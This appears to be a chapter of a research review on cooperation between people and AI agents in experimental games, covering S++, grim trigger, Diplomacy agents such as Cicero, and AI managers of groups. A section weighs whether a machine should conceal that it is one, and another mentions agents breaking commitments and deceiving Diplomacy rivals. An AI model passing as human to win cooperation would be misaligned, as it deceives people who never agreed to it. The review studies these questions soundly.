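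Participants cooperated in 46% of their moves with S++ and 41% with a person. Believing that the partner was a program lowered cooperation by about ten percentage points. Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues plot the four conditions as curves and do not print their averages. The percentages in this table are estimates based on the pooled rates and the group sizes, assuming that the penalty was ten points with both kinds of partner:

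| Actual partner | What the researchers said it was | Participants | Estimated cooperation | Trend over 50 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S++ | A person | 160 | 51% | Steady |
| A person | A person | 170 | 46% | Falling |
| S++ | A program | 188 | 41% | Steady |
| A person | A program | 180 | 36% | Falling |

S++ was better than people at getting its partners to cooperate, but only when they thought it was human. When participants knew it was a machine, they cooperated with it less than with a partner they knew was human. The two rates were about equal by the end, because cooperation between people had declined.

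The label had no significant effect in the first round. In rounds 2 and 3, people cooperated less with a supposed program, regardless of its earlier moves. The label's effect in round 2 was about half as large as the effect of the partner's first move. This pattern resembles the results of the Trust Game, where people trusted an AI as much as a person but were less willing to return its cooperation. In the repeated game, though, people also cooperated less with a supposed program after it had defected.

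People cooperated less with partners presented as programs throughout the 50 rounds, and the gap did not change significantly over time. The researchers told another 190 participants that their partner was a bot and that people do better if they treat it like a human, but this advice made essentially no difference.

The algorithm's learning may have helped the penalty persist. In this study, S++ started with an aspiration level of 3, the payoff from mutual cooperation. The level fell as people defected, and fell further when they knew they were playing with a program. A lower level makes S++ less likely to try for mutual cooperation, so people's early prejudice also makes it a worse partner later. A human partner who adapts could prolong the effect in the same way.

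The penalty may be smaller with other programs. In the experiment by Jiang and colleagues described in the previous section, calling GPT-4 Turbo a language model instead of a person lowered cooperation by about six points.

### When people know the exact strategy

People can be told exactly how a program will play, as well as that it is a machine. In *Facing the Grim Truth*, Duffy, Hopkins and Kornienko (2026) told participants that a computer would play grim trigger against them and explained what that meant. Each player earned 75 if both cooperated and 30 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector earned 120 and the other player earned 15. Participants also knew the continuation probability, which varied between supergames.

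With these payoffs, the best reply is to cooperate in every round if the continuation probability is above 0.5 and to defect in every round if it is below. At 0.7, for instance, a player expects 250 points from always cooperating and 190 from always defecting. At 0.1, the figures are 83 and 123.

The researchers tested students, online workers, and a further group of students who played mostly longer games:

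| Measure | Students | Online workers | Students, longer games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants who always chose the best reply | 2% | 1% | 3% |
| Participants who did so at least about 95% of the time | 5% | 3% | 8% |
| First-round cooperation at a probability of 0.1 | 10% | 26% | 15% |
| First-round cooperation at 0.7 (0.85 in the longer games) | 76% | 74% | 78% |
| Participants who cooperated at least once after defecting | 52% | 54% | 40% |

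A perfect record is a demanding standard, and participants did respond to the continuation probability. Students responded much more strongly than people typically do when they play each other, so knowing the machine's strategy probably helped. But many participants repeatedly made the same mistakes.

One mistake was to defect against grim trigger and then return to cooperation. Grim trigger always defects once its partner has defected, so cooperating again earned 15 points instead of 30 and could not restore mutual cooperation. Between 24% and 34% of participants made this mistake in at least three supergames, but it became less common with experience.

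Another mistake, which Duffy and colleagues call "end-timing", became more common with experience. Participants cooperated for a while and then defected in a round they guessed would be the last. But the chance that the game will end is the same after every round, so if cooperating was the best choice at the start, it still is. At a continuation probability of 0.7, defecting gains 45 points immediately and loses an average of 105 later.

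The study had no human opponents for comparison, so it does not measure the machine penalty. It shows that people do not always cooperate with a transparent, predictable strategy, even when cooperating is in their interest. Designers who rely on such a strategy also have to plan for partners who make mistakes.

Grim trigger works badly with such partners. Tit for tat would have resumed cooperating with participants who returned to cooperation, but in this game it deters defection only if the continuation probability is at least 0.75. The trigger strategies in S# are a compromise between the two. S# also announces when it punishes and forgives, which may help people who misjudge how the strategy works.

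### Language models that act for other people

A person may also use a language model to make decisions for them. Dvorak, Stumpf and colleagues (2025), in *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions*, studied this case with 2,905 participants in five one-shot games. ChatGPT sometimes decided for one of the two players, but that player still received the payoff. This table shows the size of the drop in cooperation when participants knew that ChatGPT was deciding:

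| Decision | With a person | With ChatGPT deciding |
|---|---|---|
| Trust the other player in the Trust Game | 74% | 62% |
| Cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma | 56% | 49% |
| Cooperate in the Stag Hunt | 76% | 70% |
| Choose the most common option in a coordination game | 69% | 60% |

A belief that nobody receives the machine's payoff cannot explain these results. Participants considered the AI less trustworthy and less cooperative than people, so lower expectations probably contributed. They also cooperated less with the AI in the Stag Hunt and as first players in the Trust Game, where Karpus and colleagues had found no significant drop in cooperation. The two studies described the AI differently. Participants in the ChatGPT study also stated one move in case a person was deciding and one in case the AI was, which may have encouraged them to treat the two differently.

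The penalty remained even when ChatGPT followed the absent player's stated preferences. It disappeared when participants did not know whether a person or ChatGPT had decided, even though they expected others to use the AI. Players handed over 41% of their decisions to ChatGPT when their partner could not find out and 38% when the partner would know (*p* = 0.010).

Uncertainty did lower cooperation in another experiment. In *Cooperation and coordination when others may use AI*, Atella-Suri and Kube (2026) studied people who could not consult AI themselves but knew that others in their group might. This knowledge alone reduced contributions in a public goods game and effort in a weakest-link game, where the group's result depends on the member who makes the least effort.

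Participants felt more distant from group members who might use AI and expected them to contribute less. The share of people willing to contribute if others did stayed about the same. The drop in contributions therefore seems to come from lower expectations, not from less willingness to reciprocate. It is unclear why uncertainty mattered here but not in the ChatGPT study. The games were different, and the AI advised people instead of deciding for them.

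### Should a machine conceal what it is?

The case for hiding that a partner is a machine rests mainly on the results with S++, which got more cooperation than people did only when it passed as human. Participants who cooperated more with S++ also earned more (a correlation of 0.58), so people probably also earn less when they know it is a machine. But the behavior of S++ may explain part of the correlation, since players who happen to get a cooperative partner tend both to cooperate and to earn more.

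The case for letting a program pass as human is weaker in one-shot games. If nobody receives the machine's earnings, a person who takes the larger share harms no one, and a program that passed as human would lead people to give up money for nobody's benefit.

The main objection to concealment is that people have not agreed to it. Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues point out that a machine cannot ask for permission to pass as human, because asking would reveal that it is a machine. People would have to agree in advance to a general policy of letting machines deceive them. The researchers compare such a policy to holding orchestra auditions behind a screen to prevent discrimination, but the screen makes hiring fairer to musicians, and nobody owes a machine fair treatment. Hiding the machine may also be disrespectful to the people who deal with it.

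Hiding that a partner is a machine could also harm cooperation between people. Karpus and colleagues warn that people who doubt whether a partner is human may start to exploit other humans too. The ChatGPT study found no such effect within a single session, but the results of Atella-Suri and Kube suggest the worry is reasonable.

One way to reduce the penalty without deception is to say who benefits from the machine's earnings. In the experiment by von Schenk and colleagues, naming a human recipient raised the share of generous choices from about 14% to 24%. Many companies that use such programs could truthfully say that people earn money from the programs, although a company may attract less sympathy than an individual.

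In some groups, Makovi and colleagues let players pay to reward or punish each other after each round. Either option alone increased contributions but left the penalty for supposed machines in place. When players had both options, the researchers found no clear penalty (the confidence interval ran from 1.5 tokens more for supposed machines to 2.3 tokens less). They had not predicted this, and tentatively suggest that people who received rewards from supposed machines tried contributing less to see if the rewards would continue, and that the possibility of punishment discouraged this.

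Conversation may be a more practical solution for two players. A single chat with GPT-5.2 raised people's cooperation by 35 points even though they knew it was an AI, while hiding that S++ was a machine raised it by only about ten. The games and programs were different, but the comparison suggests that letting a program talk can increase cooperation more than disguising it.

It is less certain that conversation removes the penalty itself. Anwar and Georgalos had no human pairs without chat, so they could not show that there was a penalty to remove. They also cite research in which people felt less heard by a reply once they knew an AI had written it. This may matter less in repeated games, since S# influenced people mainly by stating plans, and a plan is just as useful from a machine. Researchers could test directly whether chat removes the penalty by pairing everyone with the same model,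 varying whether participants believe it is a person, and letting only half of them chat.

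## Cooperation with several people at once

A player who stops cooperating in a two-player game hurts only their partner, but in a group this usually hurts bystanders too. In the public goods game that Makovi and colleagues used, each token in the common pool returned 0.4 tokens to each of the four players. If a player withholds 10 tokens to punish a free rider, the free rider loses 4 tokens, but so does each of the two other members. If those two respond the same way, one person's free riding can end cooperation for everyone.

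Some players can also cooperate against the rest. The maximin value then gives a player little protection, because it is calculated as if everyone else combined against them. In the board game Diplomacy, seven players compete for 34 supply centres on a map of Europe. Only one can win outright, but players rarely do well without an ally.

It is also harder to tell who broke an agreement. In Diplomacy, players negotiate privately in pairs and then all move at once. *More Victories, Less Cooperation* (Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues, 2024) counts a commitment as broken if a player agreed to a move and did not make it. By this definition, Germany breaks its word if it promises England that it will move to Sweden but goes to Denmark to defend itself against France. England sees the move but not the reason, and the other five players may not know there was an agreement.

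### Keeping a trained agent close to human play

In a balanced two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, a program can use self-play, which means playing against copies of itself, to learn a strategy that does not lose on average, whoever the opponent is. This guarantee does not hold when players need to cooperate. A group can work together under many conventions, and self-play may settle on one that no person uses. More computing power does not solve the problem, since the program already does well with its copies.

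*Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes DORA, an earlier agent that learned Diplomacy entirely by self-play. It was better than people at a two-player version, but it played the full game poorly with anyone except copies of itself. When training started from a model of human play, the agent did better, but its moves still drifted away from human ones.

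Their method penalises this drift. From records of human games, a neural network first learns *τ*(*a*), the probability that a person would choose move *a* in the current position. The agent then sets its own probabilities *π*(*a*) to maximise

Σ *π*(*a*)*Q*(*a*) − *λ* Σ *π*(*a*) ln(*π*(*a*)/*τ*(*a*)),

where *Q*(*a*) is the expected value of the move. The second sum, known as the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero if the agent plays exactly as people do and grows as its play departs from theirs. The number *λ* sets the price of departing.

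Because the probabilities must add up to 1, the derivative with respect to each *π*(*a*) has to equal the same constant at the maximum. That gives ln(*π*(*a*)/*τ*(*a*)) = *Q*(*a*)/*λ* + constant, and therefore

*π*(*a*) ∝ *τ*(*a*) exp(*Q*(*a*)/*λ*).

Suppose that people choose one move 80% of the time, although the other is worth twice as much:

| | Usual move | Better move |
|---|---|---|
| Human probability *τ* | 0.8 | 0.2 |
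| Expected value *Q* | 1 | 2 |
| Weight at *λ* = 1 | 0.8 × *e*¹ = 2.17 | 0.2 × *e*² = 1.48 |
| Agent's probability at *λ* = 1 | 60% | 40% |
| Weight at *λ* = 0.2 | 0.8 × *e*⁵ = 119 | 0.2 × *e*¹⁰ = 4,405 |
| Agent's probability at *λ* = 0.2 | 3% | 97% |

At *λ* = 1, this mixture scores 1.30 on the objective, compared with 1.20 for copying people exactly and 0.39 for always choosing the better move. A move that people never make has zero probability at any *λ*, however valuable it looks.

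In Diplomacy, the value of a move depends on what the other six players do. The algorithm therefore repeats the calculation for all seven players, updating each player's *Q* as the others' moves change. It also draws *λ* at random from a range of values, to represent people who follow habit to different degrees. For its own move, the agent uses the lowest value in the range, usually 0.0001. With *λ* this low, its move is close to a best response, so the human data affect it mostly through the agent's predictions of the other players' moves.

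### Diplodocus and Cicero against people

Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues named the resulting agent Diplodocus and entered two versions in a tournament of Diplomacy without messages. The tournament had 62 human participants and 200 games, each with one agent and six people. The players knew that one of them was a program but not which. A player's score was the square of their number of supply centres, divided by the sum of everyone's squares, so the average score in a game is 14.3%. The table gives the results with one standard error, and ranks the agents by a rating that adjusts for opponents and starting positions:

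| Agent | Average score | Rank among 43 regular participants |
|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-High | 27% ± 4% | 1 |
| Diplodocus-Low | 26% ± 4% | 3 |
| Best response to a model of human play | 23% ± 4% | 6 |
| DORA (self-play only) | 13% ± 3% | 32 |

The margins of error are too wide to show that Diplodocus was better than the best human players, or than the agent that played a best response to imitated humans. Its lead over DORA is much clearer. Three expert players judged the games without knowing which agent was which, and each named a version of Diplodocus as the agent they would most like to cooperate with.

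Cicero, described in *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, 2022), added conversation by combining a similar planning method with a language model trained on messages from about 40,000 human games. Cicero predicts everyone's moves from the board and the conversations so far, then plans a move for itself and one for the player it is talking to. For that player, it picks the move that is best for Cicero among those the player would probably accept. The language model writes a message to fit this plan, and filters remove messages that are nonsensical, contradict the plan or give too much away.

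Cicero replans whenever it sends or receives a message. Like S#, it therefore describes its current plan, which can change before it moves. Experts judged that 93% of its messages in 126 situations fitted the plan, compared with 76% when the language model was given neither the plan nor the board.

In 40 online games, Cicero scored more than twice the human average and finished in the top 10% of participants who played more than one game. Players competed for a fixed total, so Cicero could score more only if others scored less. The scores do not show whether its allies did better than they would have with a human ally.

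They also do not show how much the conversation contributed. Wongkamjan and colleagues ran two dozen more games between Cicero and people, and Cicero won nearly all of them. But participants could reliably tell that it was a program, and it persuaded and deceived others less than human players did. In 180 further games among copies of Cicero, three of the seven copies could send messages. The most useful form of messaging added 0.2 supply centres (95% interval from −0.5 to 0.9), while playing France instead of Russia added 2.8. This test could understate the value of messages in a human group, because copies of Cicero already predict each other well and so may need to talk less than people do.

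More recent work on Diplomacy uses general language models. *Democratizing Diplomacy* (2025) is a test framework that lets any such model play the full game with messages. After each negotiation, the model writes down what it agreed to, whether it intends to keep its word, and how it now regards each rival, from "Enemy" to "Ally". It needs these notes because it does not see the full conversation again when it chooses its moves. *Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy* (2025) examines how much such models still differ from people in their use of negotiation tactics.

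### The Junior High Game

Diplomacy limits cooperation because one player's success must come at the others' expense, but in the Junior High Game everyone can gain together. Skaggs, Richards and colleagues (2024), in *Fostering Collective Action in Complex Societies Using Community-Based Agents*, designed the game as a model of a society in which groups form, fight and break up. Each player tries to become popular and, in every round, divides a set of tokens between keeping them, giving them to others and using them to attack others.

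With the settings in their experiments,

new popularity = 0.8 × old popularity + 0.2 × total effect of this round's tokens.

A player's tokens count in proportion to that player's popularity, so popular players have more influence. Kept tokens have a weight of 0.95, gifts 1.3 and attacks 1.6. An attack lowers the victim's popularity and raises the attacker's by the same amount. Kept tokens also defend against attacks, and an attack takes effect only to the extent that it exceeds the defence.

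For a player with a popularity of 100 whose opponents are equally popular, one round could go as follows:

| What the player does with all their tokens | Popularity afterwards |
|---|---|
| Keeps them, with nobody attacking | 99 |
| Gives them to a partner who does the same in return | 106 |
| Attacks someone who has kept nothing | 112 |
| Attacks someone who has kept everything | 80 |

Attacking an undefended player brings the largest short-term gain. A single attacker cannot get past a full defence, but two can. If both attack a player who keeps everything, half of their attack gets through, and the victim falls from 100 to 67 while each attacker falls only to 96. A player therefore needs friends who will trade with them and help against a hostile group.

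### Agents that reason about groups

The agent that Skaggs and colleagues built for this game, called CAB for "community-aware behaviour", makes three decisions in each round:

1. It sorts the players into communities, using a standard method that looks for groups with strong ties inside them and weak ties to outsiders.
2. It considers changes to its own community, such as adding a member or joining another group. It scores each option by how cohesive and strong the group would be, how prominent the agent would be in it, and how much the members give to the agent and to each other.
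3. It keeps some tokens for defence, decides whether to attack, and gives the rest to members of the chosen group, favouring those who have reciprocated. An attack can be revenge, help for a friend or unprovoked.

Thirty numerical settings control these decisions, with separate values for when the agent is poor, average or rich. Skaggs and colleagues found the values by simulated evolution over 200 generations.

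They then had 24 experienced players take part in 18 games of eight players, with two, four or six agents per game. People ended slightly more popular than the agents, but the difference was not significant (*p* = 0.132). The two used their tokens differently:

| | Kept | Gave | Used to attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 15.8% | 75.8% | 8.4% |
| CAB agents | 37.1% | 62.9% | 0.1% |

Groups with more agents tended to be more prosperous and more equal, since the agents hardly ever attacked. Participants knew that about half of the other players were programs but could not tell which ones, so any reluctance to cooperate with machines would also have affected how they treated human partners.

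The agents were good at forming groups but poor at defending them. In one game, a person attacked another who was friends with both a third person and an agent. The third person retaliated and the agent did not. To study this weakness, Skaggs and colleagues put eight agents together with two programs that conspire to rob the weakest player. This table gives the average popularity after 30 rounds:

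| Settings of the eight CAB agents | CAB agents | Conspirators |
|---|---|---|
| Evolved without conspirators | 15.7 | 146.6 |
| Evolved with conspirators | 71.5 | 65.3 |
| Set by hand to defend friends | 262.4 | 13.2 |
| Set by hand, then evolved with conspirators | 19.6 | 125.1 |

The third row shows that the agents can defeat the conspirators if they defend each other. Evolution removed this behaviour because selecting agents by their individual results discouraged attacks. An agent that leaves the fighting to others still benefits if they win, so punishment is a public good and the free-rider problem arises again.

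Kretchmer and Crandall (2026), in *Learning to Mitigate Adversarial Threats in Mixed-Motive Societies*, largely solved this problem in simulation by changing who the agents trained with. When each agent trained only with copies of itself, any habit of defending friends also protected the agent that had it. Against two conspirators, these agents reached an average popularity of 149, compared with 81 for agents that trained with a random mix. Giving the agents trained with copies of themselves a simple chat system, which let them make accusations and announce attacks, raised their average from 149 to 181. Adding a measure of fear towards threatening groups made no significant difference on its own.

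However, people are not copies of the agent. In a study without human participants, Kretchmer and Crandall paired the improved agents with programs that imitate human players. The imitators sometimes became powerful and destroyed the agents. Without chat, the agents averaged 200 and the imitators 321. With chat, the agents averaged 230 and the imitators 244.

Skaggs and Crandall (2025) built the imitators in *Modeling Human Behavior in a Strategic Network Game with Complex Group Dynamics* by fitting CAB's settings to 335 records of individual people's play. They also fitted a version of tit for tat. On eleven measures, including inequality, reciprocity and division into groups, societies of the fitted CAB agents were the only ones that did not differ significantly from human societies. Tit for tat matched people less well, partly because an agent that copies the last round keeps switching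 its gifts back and forth. Reciprocity towards individuals does not seem to be enough to describe how people behave in groups.

Skaggs and Crandall tested the fitted agents with eight experienced players, in games with four people and four agents. The participants correctly labelled the others as human or program 56.7% of the time, compared with 57.1% expected from guessing. In one game, after two people had attacked each other, three of the four agents joined the remaining people in attacking the less well-connected of the two. Taking sides made the agents more like people, but it is not obviously better for the group. The study had only eight participants, so it also provides little evidence of how strangers would respond to such agents.

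### Managers instead of players

A program can also influence a group without playing, by acting as a manager or "social planner". It sets some of the terms on which people play, and its designers train it to maximise a result for the whole group. It has no payoff of its own and cannot cooperate or defect. Players do not need to work out its motives to protect themselves from exploitation, but they must accept its authority.

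McKee, Tacchetti and colleagues (2023), in *Scaffolding cooperation in human groups with deep reinforcement learning*, trained a manager that recommends which players in a network should be connected. Sixteen people played 15 rounds. In each round, a player chose either to cooperate with all their neighbours or to defect against all of them. Cooperating cost 0.05 per neighbour and gave each neighbour 0.10. Defecting to punish one neighbour would therefore hurt all the others, whereas cutting a link affects only the two people it connects. After each round, the manager suggested links to make or break, and the players could refuse.

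The manager learned from up to 50 million rounds with simulated players whose behaviour McKee and colleagues had fitted to human data. They then compared it with three alternatives in 48 groups with 768 participants in all. About 70% of players cooperated at the start, and the table shows how many did so in the final round:

| Recommendations | Cooperation in round 15 |
|---|---|
| None | 42.8% |
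| Random changes | 57.0% |
| Separate defectors from cooperators | 61.2% |
| Trained manager | 77.7% |

The trained manager nearly always connected cooperators with each other and broke links between defectors, but it kept defectors connected to small neighbourhoods made up almost entirely of cooperators. It was most generous early on and protected cooperators more as the game continued.

On average, defectors under this manager never earned less than cooperators. For example, a defector with three cooperating neighbours earns 0.30 in a round, while a cooperator with eight neighbours, six of whom cooperate, earns 0.60 − 0.40 = 0.20. Financial incentives therefore cannot explain why people cooperated more. McKee and colleagues suggest that fairness and conformity contributed, but they did not test this.

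A simple rule that used only the players' last choices and the round number worked about as well as the neural network. It recommended cutting a link between a cooperator and a defector with a probability of 4.8% in the first round, rising to 72.2% in the last. Cooperation declined under a different rule that produced equally dense networks of players but did not take their choices into account, so the gentle treatment of defectors was important, not just the number of connections.

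### Sharing out a common pool

In *Deep reinforcement learning can promote sustainable human behaviour*, Koster, Pîslar and colleagues (2025) gave their manager more power. Four players depend on a pool of at most 200 units, and the game ends if the pool runs out. Each round, the manager decides how much to give each player. Players return some of what they receive and keep the rest as earnings. Returned units grow by 40%, so the pool holds steady if players return about 71% of what they receive.

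The simplest rules for dividing the pool combine equal shares with shares in proportion to what each player returned last time:

allocation to player *i* = *w* × *R*/4 + (1 − *w*) × *R* × *c*ᵢ/Σ*c*

Here *R* is the size of the pool, *c*ᵢ is what player *i* returned, and *w* is between 0 and 1. With *w* = 1, everyone gets the same amount, so free riders are not penalized. With *w* = 0, a player who returns nothing in one round gets nothing in the next, so they have nothing to return and are permanently excluded. Koster and colleagues compare this to grim trigger.

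They trained the manager on neural networks that imitated human players, and first tested it in 160 groups, 40 for each rule:

| Rule | Games that lasted all 40 rounds | Of these, games with all four players still active |
|---|---|---|
| Equal shares (*w* = 1) | 5% | All |
| Half and half (*w* = 0.5) | 30% | All |
| Proportional shares (*w* = 0) | 60% | None |
| Trained manager | 65% | More than half |

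Players' total earnings were about 150% higher with the trained manager than with proportional shares, and were more equally distributed. When a player returned too little, the manager typically excluded them for one to five rounds and then made a generous offer to bring them back. The punishment is brief, as in S#'s trigger strategies, and applies only to that player.

The manager was also stricter when the pool was low. Koster and colleagues expressed this as a rule that people could understand, *w* = (*R*/200)²². A full pool (*R* = 200) gives *w* = 1 and equal shares. At 190 units, *w* is 0.32, and a player who returned nothing still gets about 15 units. At 150 units, *w* is 0.002, and the same player gets less than a tenth of a unit and is effectively excluded until the pool recovers.

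In a second experiment, groups earned about the same in total under this rule as under the trained manager, and their members' earnings were more equal. Groups later earned somewhat more under a retrained manager than under the rule, but their members' earnings were again less equal. Participants clearly preferred the rule, which they found fairer and easier to understand. The comparison was not quite even, since the instructions explained how the rule worked but gave only the trained manager's goal.

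The trained manager became more effective as players gained experience. When 80 groups played three games in a row, total earnings rose from the first game to the third under the manager and fell under proportional shares. All the participants in these experiments came from Britain and the United States.

*Exploring cooperation mechanisms via deep reinforcement learning in network common-pool resource games* (2026) combines the two settings, with a manager that allocates resources from overlapping local pools on a network. It too reduces the trained manager to simple rules, based on the available resources and each player's number of connections. Its players are simulated and tend to copy whoever is doing better, so it has not yet shown that the rules work with people.

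### Taking these agents to another game

None of these agents has succeeded with people in more than one game. Separate agents played Diplomacy with and without messages. S++ needs only the payoffs to start playing a new two-player game, while the designs for groups need records of human play, a new set of rules, or both.

The methods are more general than the agents built with them. An earlier form of the method behind Diplodocus predicted human moves better than plain imitation in several games. The training procedure that Koster and colleagues used makes no assumptions about the structure of the game, but they needed several hundred human games to build their simulated players, and the dataset for Cicero had 125,261 games. CAB's settings need far less data, but its choices between keeping, giving and attacking fit only the Junior High Game.

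The simple rules taken from the trained managers may be the easiest part to reuse, because they need no further training. Both rules avoid permanent exclusion, but the network manager was lenient early and stricter later, while the common-pool manager became more lenient as resources grew. A designer with a new game would still have to find out which pattern suits it.
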